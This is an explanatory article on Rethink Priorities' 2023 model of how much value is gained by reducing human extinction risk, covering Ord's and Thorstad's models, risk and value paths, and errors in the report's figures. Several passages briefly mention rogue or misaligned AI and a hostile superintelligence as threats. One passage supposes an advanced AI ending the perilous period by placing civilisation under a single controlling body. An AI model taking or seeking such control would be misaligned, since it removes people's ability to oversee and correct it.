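# "How bad would human extinction be?": Rethink Priorities' model of the future's value

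## The simple model of extinction risk before October 2023

*How bad would human extinction be?* is a report by Arvo Muñoz Morán of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how to do the most good with limited resources. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 23 October 2023. It presents a mathematical model of the value of humanity's future and how much value an action adds by making extinction less likely.

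The report belongs to the CURVE sequence ("Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation"), a series of ten posts about how to split resources between global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Bob Fischer and Hayley Clatterbuck, who introduced the series for Rethink Priorities, set out to examine the common claims that we ought to set priorities by maximising expected value and that doing so favours reducing existential risk over everything else. Muñoz Morán used expected value throughout and asked whether it really gives existential risk that priority.

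The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of saving a thousand lives has the same expected value as saving ten lives for certain. Someone who maximises expected value takes the option with the highest sum, however unlikely it is to succeed. If humanity could last for millions of years, a tiny chance of securing that future might have a higher expected value than any good one could do for people alive today.

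The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines existential risk as the risk of either the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or a permanent, drastic loss of its potential. A worldwide tyranny that never ended would count, even if humanity survived. Extinction risk is a narrower term for the probability that humanity ends in a given period, after which the model counts no further value. Most earlier writers on the model used the wider term, but their equations include only extinction, and Muñoz Morán called this usage a misnomer.

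### Ord and Adamczewski's model

The philosopher Toby Ord started this line of work with *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014), which presented a simple model in which the value of reducing the risk is "large, but not overwhelming". *The expected value of the long-term future* (Adamczewski, 2017) built on it, and also circulates as a manuscript under the name Thomas M. Sittler (2018).

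Both men were reacting to a cruder calculation, in which humanity's full potential has an immense value A and R is the total probability of never reaching it. The future is then worth (1 − R)A, so lowering R by even a tiny amount adds that fraction of A to the future's value. Adamczewski objected that R, the risk over all time, is poorly understood, and that people can easily use this century's risk instead by mistake. The formula also assigns no value to partial success, though a civilisation that lasts a thousand centuries before dying out has surely achieved something.

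Ord's model goes century by century. Each century that humanity survives has value v. In every century there is the same probability r of extinction, and after extinction there is nothing more to count. The chance of getting through one century is (1 − r), through two it is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth 4v, or four centuries like ours, if the extinction risk is 20% per century, and 99v if it is 1%. Half of that 99v comes from the next 69 centuries, so unless the risk is extremely low, the "long-term future" in this model means thousands of years rather than billions.

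Now suppose that someone can remove a fraction f of this century's risk, with no effect on any later century. What is that worth?

1. The risk this century falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving the century rises by f·r.
2. Survival brings the value of this century, v, plus everything that comes afterwards. Seen from the start of the next century the odds look exactly as they do today, so what comes afterwards is worth v(1 − r)/r.
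3. Those two amounts add up to v/r.
4. The action is therefore worth f·r × v/r, which is f·v.

The gain from cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on r. For example, halving the risk gains half a century's value whether r is 20% or 1%. If r is 20%, the chance of surviving this century rises from 80% to 90%. Survival is worth 5v, so the value of the future rises from 4v to 4.5v. If r is 1%, the chance of survival rises only from 99% to 99.5%, but survival is worth 100v, so the value of the future rises from 99v to 99.5v. A higher risk leaves more risk to remove but makes the future less valuable, and the two effects cancel. Adamczewski quotes Ord's comment that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes". Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only v.

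Much depends on measuring the action as a fraction of the risk. If it is measured in percentage points, each point removed is worth more when the risk is low, because the expected future is longer. Ord and Adamczewski chose fractions because they expected the last few points to be the hardest to remove. That seems reasonable, though it is a guess. Ord also pointed out that half a century of civilisation is a large benefit, roughly in proportion to the sacrifices it might require. To halve the risk, people might have to give up new technologies or live under much heavier surveillance.

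The other big assumption is that risk stays constant, which Adamczewski was unsure about. If a handful of causes, such as great-power war and pandemics, produce most of the danger, then a humanity that has survived for a thousand centuries has probably dealt with them, and its risk should be low. But if invention is like drawing balls from an urn that never runs out, and any draw might be the black ball that ends civilisation, then some risk remains however long we last. He also calculated that if risk stood at 10% per century for a thousand years and then dropped to 0.1% for good, halving this century's risk would add nearly 20 centuries to humanity's expected lifespan, compared with half a century in the constant-risk model.

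### Thorstad's argument from pessimism

The philosopher David Thorstad used the model against a pair of beliefs that often go together. The first, existential risk pessimism, is that the risk this century is very high, say 20%. Ord has put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction. The second, the astronomical value thesis, is that the best available ways of reducing the risk have astronomical value, enough to outweigh nearly every other way of doing good. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) argues that pessimism does not support the thesis and often undermines it, even though we usually do more about probable threats than improbable ones.

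On the simple model, pessimism is irrelevant because r does not appear in f·v. The value f·v can also be small. Thorstad's example is an action that removes a trillionth of this century's risk, which is worth a trillionth of a century of human life. With eight billion people alive, that is less than one year of one person's life, and lifting several people out of poverty could easily do more good. If the reduction is measured in percentage points instead, pessimism lowers its value, and the same reduction is worth a hundred times more if the risk is 0.2% than if it is 20%.

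The problem may be that the model holds v, the value of each century, fixed. Future centuries may have more people, living longer and better lives. Thorstad let the value of the Nth century grow in proportion to N, then to N², and in an appendix to N³. The table shows the gain from removing 10% of this century's risk.

| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
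| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear (N) | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic (N²) | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | about 5 million v |
| Cubic (N³) | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v | about 75 billion v |

Growth raises the expected value of the future at any level of extinction risk, but far more when the risk is low. The most valuable centuries are the distant ones, and a humanity that faces a 20% risk of extinction per century will probably not survive to reach them. The table therefore shows astronomical values only under optimistic assumptions about risk.

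Thorstad next dropped the assumption that an action protects only the present century. Cutting the risk to zero for N centuries gains N·v, because those centuries become certain and the usual risk resumes afterwards. Permanently cutting the risk in every century by a fraction f gains f/(1 − f) × v/r. At r = 20%, a permanent 10% cut (from 20% to 18%) is worth only five-ninths of a century, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries. These are generous cases, because it is hard to think of anything we could do now that would still reduce risk in a million years.

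### The Time of Perils

Thorstad thought the Time of Perils hypothesis, named after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, could rescue the pessimist. On this hypothesis, extinction risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives this period. In the simple model, one number, r, sets both how much risk there is to remove today and how long the future would last, so the two effects cancel. The hypothesis avoids this cancellation by letting today's risk differ from later risk, so there can be plenty of danger now and still a very long future.

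Let the perilous period last N centuries at risk r, and let the risk after that be r_l per century. The safe future is then worth v(1 − r_l)/r_l, and removing a fraction f of this century's risk gains

f·v[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − r_l)/r_l

The part before the plus sign can never exceed v. The rest is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of safety. If r is 20%, the perilous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1%, removing 10% of this century's risk is worth 16v. (Thorstad's running text says 160, but his formula and table give 16.) If the later risk is 0.01%, the gain is 160v. With a later risk of 0.1% but a longer perilous period, the gain falls to 2.8v at ten centuries and 0.1v at fifty, which is no better than in the simple model. With a later risk of 1%, the gain is only 1.6v even if the perilous period lasts just two centuries.

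Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will pass after the weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving until then. If it will last all year, survival is so unlikely that the person does better to enjoy the time left. So the pessimist needs a Time of Perils that is short and followed by very low risk.

Thorstad doubted that we have good grounds to expect this. Pessimists think risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and technology will presumably keep getting more powerful. Their reasoning therefore seems to imply that risk will rise. He considered three replies.

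Sagan and Ord's favoured reply is that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad found that this lacked detail. One example is greater unity between nations. Several countries already hold 5% of the world's people, so merging all nations into a single actor would multiply the number of people it answers to, and hence its stake in survival, by at most twenty compared with one of those countries. The pessimist needs risk to fall from 20% to 0.1% or lower, a factor of at least two hundred. This comparison is rough, because risk need not fall in proportion to a government's stake in reducing it, but Thorstad is right that the optimists have not described a mechanism.

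Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic model gives one reason why risk might fall. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should put more resources into safety. Under some conditions, the optimal allocation of resources drives risk towards zero. Thorstad thought this was among the best arguments available, but he had two main objections. First, the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while pessimists worry most about technologies such as engineered pathogens and rogue AI. Even safety technology can be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. Second, the model assumes that societies allocate resources optimally, but each country would rather let the others pay for global safety.

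The remaining possibility is space settlement. Colonies would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. A settlement on Mars would be a poor defence against a hostile superintelligence. Distances of many light years might help, but people will not be spread that widely for millennia, so a perilous period that ended this way would be long.

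These objections weaken the particular arguments, but they give little reason to think that risk will stay high. Risk must have been far lower in the past, since at 20% per century the chance of surviving fifty centuries is about one in seventy thousand. An advanced AI might also end the perilous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage the other risks. This may be the most important route to safety, but Thorstad set it aside as too difficult to treat in one paper. His verdict in an earlier version for the Effective Altruism Forum, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022), covered only arguments that do not appeal to AI. This is a large gap, because many pessimists attribute much of the risk to AI. Rethink Priorities examined the premises of the AI route in a separate CURVE report.

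### The six assumptions

In the full version of his report, *Technical Report*, Muñoz Morán broke the simple model down into six assumptions:

1. Every century of human existence has the same value.
2. The extinction risk is the same in every century.
3. Nothing after extinction has any value.
4. An action removes a fraction of the existing risk.
5. The action lowers risk in the present century only.
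6. No unit of time is shorter than a century.

He kept two of them. One was that a world after human extinction has no value, and he thought that changing this would mean changing the whole approach. The other was fractional reduction, which builds in diminishing returns. Like Adamczewski, he found that realistic.

Muñoz Morán relaxed the other four assumptions. Adamczewski and Thorstad had already relaxed most of them in places, with falling risk, growing value and permanent protection, but they tried few combinations and still used steps of a century. Such long steps are too coarse for some practical questions, such as the effect of a law restricting computing power for AI that a new government might repeal after five years. Muñoz Morán's version therefore runs year by year, lets risk and value change over time, and allows protection to last for any number of years.

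## The October 2023 model: risk, growth in value and lasting protection

Ord's model used the same risk and the same value for every future century. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, the full technical version of Muñoz Morán's report, replaces these constants with two sequences. Each year t has its own extinction risk, r_t, and its own value, v_t, which counts only if humanity survives that year.

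### The general equation

To reach the end of year 3, humanity has to survive years 1, 2 and 3, so its chance is (1 − r_1)(1 − r_2)(1 − r_3). Write S_t for the same product up to year t. The expected value of the world's future, E(w), is each year's value times the chance of surviving that far, summed over all years:

E(w) = S_1·v_1 + S_2·v_2 + S_3·v_3 + … + S_T·v_T

T is the last year of the universe and can be infinite. If every year has the same risk and the same value, this model is the same as Ord's, but with years instead of centuries.

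An action M lowers some of the risks. Call the world with those lower risks w′. The action is worth the difference between the two futures:

E(M) = E(w′) − E(w)

This can be negative. An action that caused political instability and so made nuclear war more likely would raise some of the r_t and reduce the total. Someone could also try to raise the values without changing the risks, but Muñoz Morán left such actions for a separate analysis.

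The unit of value is the world-year, v_c, defined as one year of the world as it was in 2023. With about 8 billion people at 0.85 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, years of life in full health) each, a world-year is about 6.8 billion QALYs.

Nobody knows the thousands of risks and values that the equation needs. In a companion notebook of runnable code, Muñoz Morán (2023) supplied four risk paths and five value paths, which combine into twenty scenarios. Readers can change any number or enter their own paths.

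### Four risk paths

All four paths start at a risk of about 20% per century, the figure Thorstad used for pessimists. The matching yearly risk p satisfies (1 − p)^100 = 0.8, which gives p = 0.2229%. This is slightly more than 0.2%, a hundredth of 20%, because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the previous years.

On the constant path, risk stays at 0.2229% a year for ever. On the Time of Perils path, it stays at that level for 100 years and then drops to 0.01% a year, or about 1% per century. Muñoz Morán introduced the lower figure "for no particular reason".

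In the Great Filters path, high risk can return. Muñoz Morán took the term "great filter" from a 1998 essay by Robin Hanson. It means a hurdle that a civilisation must overcome to last. Under his hypothesis, humanity will face one or more periods of unusually high risk, and risk will otherwise be low. If AI is the first filter, later ones might be escaping the dying sun or meeting hostile aliens. The Time of Perils is the special case with one filter, so the general hypothesis is at least as likely, though less specific. The default has two filters: 100 years at 0.2229%, 500 years at 0.01%, another 100 years at 0.2229%, and 0.01% from then on.

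The last path is exponential decay, in which humanity gradually gets better at surviving:

r(t) = r_0·e^(−λt) + r_∞

r_0 is the starting risk of 0.2229% a year, λ is the rate of decay, 0.0001 a year, and r_∞ is the level that risk approaches, one in a billion a year. With these numbers the picture is not optimistic, though Muñoz Morán presented it that way. Risk takes about 6,900 years to halve and about 31,000 years to fall to the 0.01% that the Time of Perils path reaches after a century. The total danger over the decline equals that of 10,000 years at today's rate, and humanity's chance of surviving it is about one in five billion.

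The defaults imply these chances of survival:

| Risk path | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 80% | 11% | 1 in 5 billion |
| Time of Perils | 80% | 73% | 30% |
| Two Great Filters | 80% | 59% | 24% |
| Exponential decay | 80% | 12% | 1 in 1.3 million |

For the first thousand years, exponential decay is almost the same as constant risk. A faster decay would give a very different path, so we learn little about the path from knowing only that the decay is exponential.

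### Five value paths

Value can stay constant or grow in proportion to time (linear), time squared (quadratic) or time cubed (cubic). The fifth path, logistic growth, is exponential growth that slows as it approaches a cap.

The linear and quadratic paths come from Thorstad, who measured time in centuries. If year 2 simply took the place of century 2, cubic value would be 8 times today's next year and 27 times today's the year after. To keep the original pace, Muñoz Morán set the value of year y at

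v(y) = (y/100 + 0.99)^n × v_c

where n is 0 for constant value, 1 for linear, 2 for quadratic and 3 for cubic. Year 1 is then worth one world-year on every path. Year 101, the first year of the next century, is worth 2 on the linear path, 4 on the quadratic and 8 on the cubic, and value rises smoothly in between. The conversion matters a great deal. With constant risk and cubic value, the notebook puts the whole future at about 302,000 world-years with it and 242 billion without it.

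Even after this conversion, Muñoz Morán called an eightfold rise within a century "quite optimistic". The reasoning behind cubic growth comes from a model of space settlement by the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2023) in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, a paper on whether the far future is too unpredictable to guide our choices. In the model, a civilisation spreads outwards at a constant speed. The radius of the settled region grows in proportion to time, so its volume, which Tarsney took as a rough measure of resources, grows with the cube of time. Economists often assume exponential growth, but he pointed out that they mean growth in consumption, which adds less and less to welfare.

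This supports cubic growth in the distant future better than in the next hundred years. Tarsney assumed that humanity would eventually begin to settle other stars, but value on the notebook's cubic path starts growing immediately, by 3% in the first year. That early growth would have to come from something other than interstellar settlement.

The logistic path also starts at about 3% a year. Its formula is

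v_t = c / (1 + ((c − s)/s)·e^(−γt))

with a cap c of one million world-years per year, a growth rate γ of 0.03, and a starting value s chosen so that year 1 is worth one world-year. Value doubles roughly every 23 years at first, reaches half the cap after about 460 years and is within 1% of it after about 615.

| Value after | Constant | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
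| 100 years | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 500 years | 1 | 6 | 36 | 216 | 766,000 |
| 1,000 years | 1 | 11 | 121 | 1,331 | 1 million |
| 10,000 years | 1 | 101 | 10,201 | 1.03 million | 1 million |
| 100,000 years | 1 | 1,001 | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 million |

Muñoz Morán includes a cap because humans can reach only so much matter in an expanding universe. The cap's level, however, is a million because cubic growth reaches that value after about 10,000 years. Any physical limit would also apply to cubic growth, yet the cubic path continues past a million and is a thousand times higher than the cap after 100,000 years. The two paths therefore reflect different guesses about what is possible, as well as different speeds of growth.

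Value is positive on all five paths. When a reader asked about this, Muñoz Morán agreed that a good future is not certain and that someone should examine paths with negative value.

### How much protection, and for how long

As in Ord's model, an action removes a fraction f of the existing risk, called its relative reduction. The reduction lasts for P years, called the action's persistence. In each of the first P years the risk is (1 − f)r_t instead of r_t, and after that it returns to its original path. For example, if the yearly risks are 50%, 50%, 20% and 40%, an action with f = 0.5 and P = 3 changes them to 25%, 25%, 10% and 40%.

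An AI law that the next government repeals might have a persistence of five years, while a shield in space against asteroids might last for thousands of years. Muñoz Morán calculated results for persistences of 1, 5, 50, 500 and 2,000 years, assuming that protection starts immediately.

Muñoz Morán doubted that real actions reach the upper end of this range, and suggested that persistence is unlikely to exceed 50 years. Political and technological changes weaken the effects of most actions, and other people might have done the same thing a little later. Suppose you reduce risk for ten years, but someone else would have taken the same action in year five. He asked how much of the ten years should count as your doing, and left the question for future work.

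He accepted that some actions might reduce risk a lot for a short time, or a little for a long time, but thought that few reduce it a lot for a long time. Arepo, a commenter on the Rethink Priorities post, named two possible exceptions: benign AI and self-sustaining settlements on other planets. Muñoz Morán replied that these achievements might well lower risk for a long time, but that any single intervention is unlikely to bring them much closer. This is a fair reply, but it concerns f. A small contribution to a permanent solution has a tiny f and an enormous P, and a 50-year limit on persistence would exclude it.

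For his main results, Muñoz Morán set f at 0.0001, which means the action removes 0.01% of the existing risk, not 0.01 percentage points. If the risk is 0.2229% a year, the action lowers it by about 0.00002 percentage points, or one chance in 4.5 million. A cut of 0.01 percentage points would be about 450 times larger, and on the Time of Perils path it would remove all the risk that remains after the first century. The original post confusingly called f "one basis point", which normally means a hundredth of a percentage point. A reader named Vasco noticed this, and Muñoz Morán agreed to improve the wording.

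### A worked example

For example, an action might halve extinction risk for five years, so f = 0.5 and P = 5. A real policy would probably achieve far less, but these values make the arithmetic easy to follow. In this example, risk follows the Time of Perils path, value is constant, and the universe lasts 10,000 years.

1. Without the action, the chance of surviving the first five years is (1 − 0.002229)^5, or 98.89%.
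2. With it, the yearly risk in those years is 0.11145%, and the chance of surviving them is 99.44%.
3. From year 6 onwards the yearly risks are the same in both cases. Humanity is still more likely to be alive in each of those years, because it was more likely to get through the first five. Every later S_t is 0.56% higher than it would have been (this is a proportion, not percentage points).
4. Since each year is worth one world-year, adding up the S_t gives the value of the future.

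| Period | Without the action | With the action | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 100 | 89.53 | 90.02 | 0.49 |
| Years 101 to 10,000 | 5,027.00 | 5,055.14 | 28.14 |
| Total | 5,116.53 | 5,145.16 | 28.63 |

The action is worth about 28.6 world-years, or 195 billion QALYs. More than 98% of this value comes from people who would live after the first century, long after the action had stopped working. If the risk stayed at 0.2229% forever, the same action would gain only about 2.5 world-years.

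The text of the technical report mistakenly describes a risk of 0.2229% a year as roughly a one-in-five chance of *surviving* the century, but this is the chance of extinction, as Muñoz Morán's own footnote shows. A one-in-five chance of survival would need a risk of about 1.6% a year. The calculation uses the right number, so the mistake doesn't affect the result.

The 10,000-year limit also affects the result more than it seems to, because humanity still has a 30% chance of being alive at that point. Muñoz Morán remarked that we could treat the universe in this example as infinite because the answer levels off as T grows, but it has not levelled off by year 10,000. Running the same scenario for 40,000 years in the Muñoz Morán notebook gives a gain of 44.4 world-years.

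### When the total is finite

In a universe that never ends, the sum might be infinite. If it were infinite both with and without an action, we couldn't find the action's value by subtracting one from the other. And if one scenario had infinite value, even a tiny probability of it would outweigh all the others.

Muñoz Morán proved that neither problem arises in his twenty scenarios. He used the ratio test, a standard result about infinite sums. If the ratio of each term to the one before it approaches a limit below 1, the terms eventually shrink fast enough for the total to be finite.

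1. Year t contributes S_t·v_t. Dividing the next year's contribution by this one gives (1 − r_(t+1)) × v_(t+1)/v_t, because the rest of the survival product cancels.
2. Suppose that yearly risk settles at some level r_∞ above zero. Then 1 − r_(t+1) approaches 1 − r_∞, which is below 1.
3. On all five value paths, v_(t+1)/v_t approaches 1. Constant value never changes, and logistic value levels off at its cap. Linear, quadratic and cubic value keep growing, but by an ever smaller percentage. Going from 2 to 3 multiplies a cube by more than three, while going from 1,000,000 to 1,000,001 hardly changes it.
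4. The whole ratio therefore approaches 1 − r_∞, and the total is finite.
5. The same steps apply to the world with the action, so the difference between the two totals is finite as well.

The chance of survival keeps shrinking by a fixed percentage each year, and growth in value can offset this for a very long time, but not for ever. Cubic growth stays above 0.01% a year for about 30,000 years, so on the Time of Perils path each year until then contributes more than the last. With exponential decay, where risk approaches one in a billion, the contributions keep rising for about three billion years. In the Muñoz Morán notebook, year 10 million alone contributes about 204,000 world-years, despite a survival chance of one in five billion. A calculation that stops after 100,000 years misses nearly all of this value, and Muñoz Morán warned readers that the sum can appear to have settled when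 it has not.

The proof fails if value grows exponentially without a cap, because the total is then infinite whenever growth outpaces risk. If long-run risk is 0.01% a year, steady growth only slightly above 0.01% a year is enough. If value kept growing at the logistic path's initial rate of 3%, the total would stay finite only if risk stayed at about 3% a year for ever.

The test is also inconclusive if risk falls all the way to zero, because the ratio then approaches exactly 1 on these value paths. If r_∞ in the exponential decay path were zero rather than one in a billion, humanity would have about a one-in-five-billion chance of never dying out, which would make the total expected value infinite even if the value of each year stayed constant. But the total can still be finite if risk approaches zero slowly enough. If the risk in year t were 2/(t + 2), for instance, the chance of survival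 would shrink so quickly that, with constant value, the total would be just one world-year.

Uncertainty about the risk can also make the expected value infinite. In a Forum thread that opens with the question *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, one commenter imagined a constant risk per century that could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every level equally likely. The chance of surviving at least n centuries is then 1/(n + 1). The commenter used this example to show how estimated risk should fall the longer humanity survives, but it also gives an infinite total, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. The total is finite for any particular risk above zero, but the average over all of them is infinite. So the proof covers someone who spreads their belief over the twenty scenarios, but not someone who thinks that long-run risk might be arbitrarily close to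 zero.

Vasco argued in the comments that an action's value would be finite even if risk fell to zero. He suggested that, far enough ahead, we have no reason to expect the risks to differ between a world where someone acted and one where nobody did. This is plausible, but in the model it would not by itself make the value finite. In the worked example, the yearly risks are the same with or without the action from year 6 onwards, yet the action still adds value in every later year because extinction is permanent.

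Muñoz Morán suggested that physics may limit how long the future lasts, through the heat death of the universe, the decay of protons or the amount of matter within reach. If T is finite, the sum is finite whatever happens to risk, but its size may depend heavily on when the future ends.

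## What the twenty scenarios show, and how much long-run risk decides

Muñoz Morán calculated the value of removing 0.01% of the existing extinction risk in all twenty scenarios, for each of his five persistences. These are his results for five years of protection, in world-years:

| Risk path | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
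| Time of Perils | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two Great Filters | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Exponential decay | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The largest result is about 110 million times the smallest. Muñoz Morán compared this to the difference between walking 17 centimetres from London Bridge and walking from there to Sydney. Even the smallest result is worth about 3.4 million QALYs, because a world-year is such a large unit. Whether that is a lot depends on what the action costs, which the model doesn't include.

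### A shortcut

Most of the table follows from one short formula. Suppose that an action protects humanity for a single year. It raises the chance of surviving that year from 1 − r to 1 − r + f·r, which multiplies it by 1 + f·r/(1 − r). Humanity has to survive that year to reach any later one, so the value of the whole future rises in the same proportion:

E(M) = f·r/(1 − r) × E(w)

With the default numbers, the action adds about one part in 4.5 million to the value of the future. If risk and value are constant, the future is worth 448 world-years and the gain is 0.0001 world-years, which equals Ord's f·v with years in place of centuries. On the Time of Perils path with constant value, the future is worth about 8,090 world-years and the gain is 0.0018 world-years. Five years of protection are worth almost exactly five times as much as one year.

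All twenty scenarios start with nearly the same yearly risk, so a short-lived action raises the future's value by about the same fraction in each. The differences in the table therefore come almost entirely from how much the future is worth in each scenario.

### Growth, persistence and a second filter

Growth and safety reinforce each other. With constant value, switching from constant risk to the Time of Perils makes the action 18 times more valuable. With constant risk, switching from constant to cubic value makes it about 680 times more valuable. If these effects were independent, the two changes together would multiply the result by about 12,000, but they multiply it by 110 million. Under constant risk, humanity has only an 11% chance of lasting a thousand years, so it is unlikely to reach the distant years when cubic value becomes enormous. The Time of Perils path gives it a reasonable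 chance of getting there.

Logistic growth gives the highest values under constant risk because it gets close to its cap within about six centuries, when humanity still has about a one-in-four chance of being alive. On the Time of Perils path, cubic growth gives higher values because it has no cap.

How long protection lasts affects the result much less than how fast value grows. On the Time of Perils path, with one year of protection, switching from constant to cubic value multiplies the result by about 6 million. Extending the protection from one year to 2,000 years multiplies the result by less than 200 on that path, and by between about 260 and 1,500 on the other risk paths.

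Each extra year of protection adds less value than the one before, for two reasons. Humanity may already be extinct by the time that year arrives, and risk may have fallen by then, leaving less to remove. Muñoz Morán emphasised the first reason, and wrote that an extra year is "much more valuable" for an action that lasts one year than for one that lasts 100. But with constant risk and value, it is only about 25% more valuable. On the Time of Perils path it is about 23 times more valuable, mainly because year 101 falls after the dangerous period, when there is 22 times less risk to remove.

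Returns to longer protection hardly diminish over the first 50 years. In every scenario, 50 years of protection are worth between 47 and 50 times as much as one year. So if Muñoz Morán is right that persistence is unlikely to exceed 50 years, doubling an action's persistence nearly doubles its value.

A second Great Filter lowers the value of short-lived protection by 18–19%. It cuts the chance of surviving one century from 99% to 80%, so nearly everything after that century is worth about a fifth less. Each further filter matters less than the one before, because humanity is less likely to reach it. In the Muñoz Morán notebook, 100 filters reduce the value of a future with cubic growth by a factor of only about 500.

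If protection lasts 2,000 years, the second filter makes the action about 23% *more* valuable, because the action then reduces risk during both filters, which more than makes up for the less valuable future. Muñoz Morán concluded that work that helps with several filters, such as improving how institutions make decisions, could become more valuable as we expect more filters. This is the opposite of Thorstad's pattern, in which pessimism lowers the value of reducing risk, though the effect disappears if protection lasts many thousands of years.

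### Mistakes in the summary figures

Several figures in Muñoz Morán's text don't match his own table of results:

| Comparison | In the text | In the table |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic against constant value, Time of Perils | 11 million times | 6 million times |
| Highest value with persistence up to 50 years | 2 billion world-years | 546,000 world-years |
| Reduction from a second filter | about 25% | 18–19% |
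| Largest effect of persistence, constant risk and value | 30 times | 443 times |

The "two billion" is the most serious of these, because Muñoz Morán used it as the top of his overall range. It probably comes from an earlier run in which the action removed half of the risk. The notebook gives 2.8 billion world-years for that run with 50 years of protection. The 25% may come from reversing the comparison, since the Time of Perils values are 22–24% higher than those with two filters. His general conclusion that the answer depends heavily on the scenario still holds, because the correct range is enormous, from 0.0001 to 546,000 world-years.

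### How low can risk go?

The Time of Perils results also depend heavily on the long-run risk of 0.01% a year. A commenter on the Forum post pointed out that, at this rate, a civilisation has only about a one in 10⁴³ chance of surviving another million years, even if it has already lasted two million. The commenter thought this basically amounted to assuming that a long-lived, technologically advanced civilisation is impossible.

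Humanity's past gives some support to this objection. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used *Homo sapiens*' survival for at least 200,000 years to estimate an upper limit on natural extinction risk. If the risk were one in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million. They concluded that natural risk is almost certainly lower than this, and probably below one in 87,000 a year. Muñoz Morán's "low" risk is one in 10,000.

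Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether survivorship bias distorts their limits, since nobody would be here to do the calculation if our ancestors had died out. Across several models, the bias usually changed the limits by less than a factor of two. The main exception was a model they found implausible, in which a species always needs a fixed, very long time to develop science. Their limit covers only natural risks, so it does not rule out a total risk of 0.01% a year. But it does mean that the default requires human-made dangers, or some other new threat, to continue for ever after the Time of Perils has supposedly ended.

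How much would a lower figure matter? Let r_l be the yearly long-run risk and let value grow as the nth power of time. Muñoz Morán's formulas for constant risk imply that the future after the dangerous century is worth roughly

0.8 × n! / (100^n × r_l^(n+1))

world-years, where 0.8 is the chance of surviving that century and n! is 1, 1, 2 or 6 for constant, linear, quadratic or cubic value. For cubic value and the default risk, this gives 4.8 × 10¹⁰ world-years, within about 2% of the figure implied by his table.

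The power is n + 1 because lower long-run risk lengthens the future, and growth makes the later years more valuable. If long-run risk is ten times lower, the future lasts ten times longer on average. With cubic growth, a typical year in that future is also worth a thousand times more, so the total value is 10,000 times higher. Halving the long-run risk makes the cubic result 16 times larger.

Changes in today's risk have a much smaller effect than this. On the Time of Perils path, a higher risk this century lets the action remove more risk but makes humanity less likely to reach safety. When the safe future provides nearly all the value, the gain is highest at a risk of 1% a year, or 63% for the century, where it is still only about twice the default result.

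### Shulman's estimate

Estimates of long-run risk differ by several orders of magnitude. *The discount rate is not zero*, a 2022 Forum essay, argued that risk will remain substantial because old threats persist, new ones keep appearing and dangerous technology gets easier to obtain. It estimated that humanity can expect to last another 8,200 years, very close to the 8,090 world-years in Muñoz Morán's Time of Perils scenario with constant value.

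In *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'* (2022), the researcher Carl Shulman replied that risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He expected advanced technology to protect people from natural disasters, pandemics and nuclear winter, and space settlements to keep a local disaster from reaching everyone. He also argued that aligned AI could block threats from misaligned AI and enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He thought humanity had a better than even chance of reaching this stable state.

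Asked how much risk would remain, Shulman guessed about one in a million per century, roughly the rate at which he expected encounters with alien civilisations. That is one in 100 million a year, or 10,000 times lower than Muñoz Morán's default. This table shows what it would do to the Time of Perils results for five years of protection:

| Value path | Default long-run risk | Shulman's long-run risk | Increase |
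|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.009 | 89 | 10⁴ times |
| Linear | 0.9 | 89 million | 10⁸ times |
| Quadratic | 182 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹² times |
| Cubic | 54,600 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 10¹⁶ times |
| Logistic | 8,620 | 89 million | 10⁴ times |

Shulman's figure is a guess, and he excluded some possibilities, such as that we live in a simulation that someone shuts down. Another participant in the thread on *The discount rate is not zero* doubted that aligned AI would stop misaligned AI reliably enough, and thought this danger alone might leave a risk of 1–5% per century. The bottom of that range is Muñoz Morán's default. Shulman replied that aligned systems would already have taken up the room for explosive growth, so a rogue AI would be vastly outnumbered. This seems plausible if one coalition of trustworthy systems gets that far ahead, but that is a lot to assume.

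The 10¹⁶-fold increase also requires value to keep growing with the cube of time for hundreds of millions of years. A civilisation expanding at even 1% of the speed of light would leave our galaxy long before then, and the space between galaxies is mostly empty. If growth stops at the logistic path's cap, the lower risk multiplies the result by only 10,000. So how much long-run risk matters depends heavily on whether growth has a limit.

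### Learning from survival

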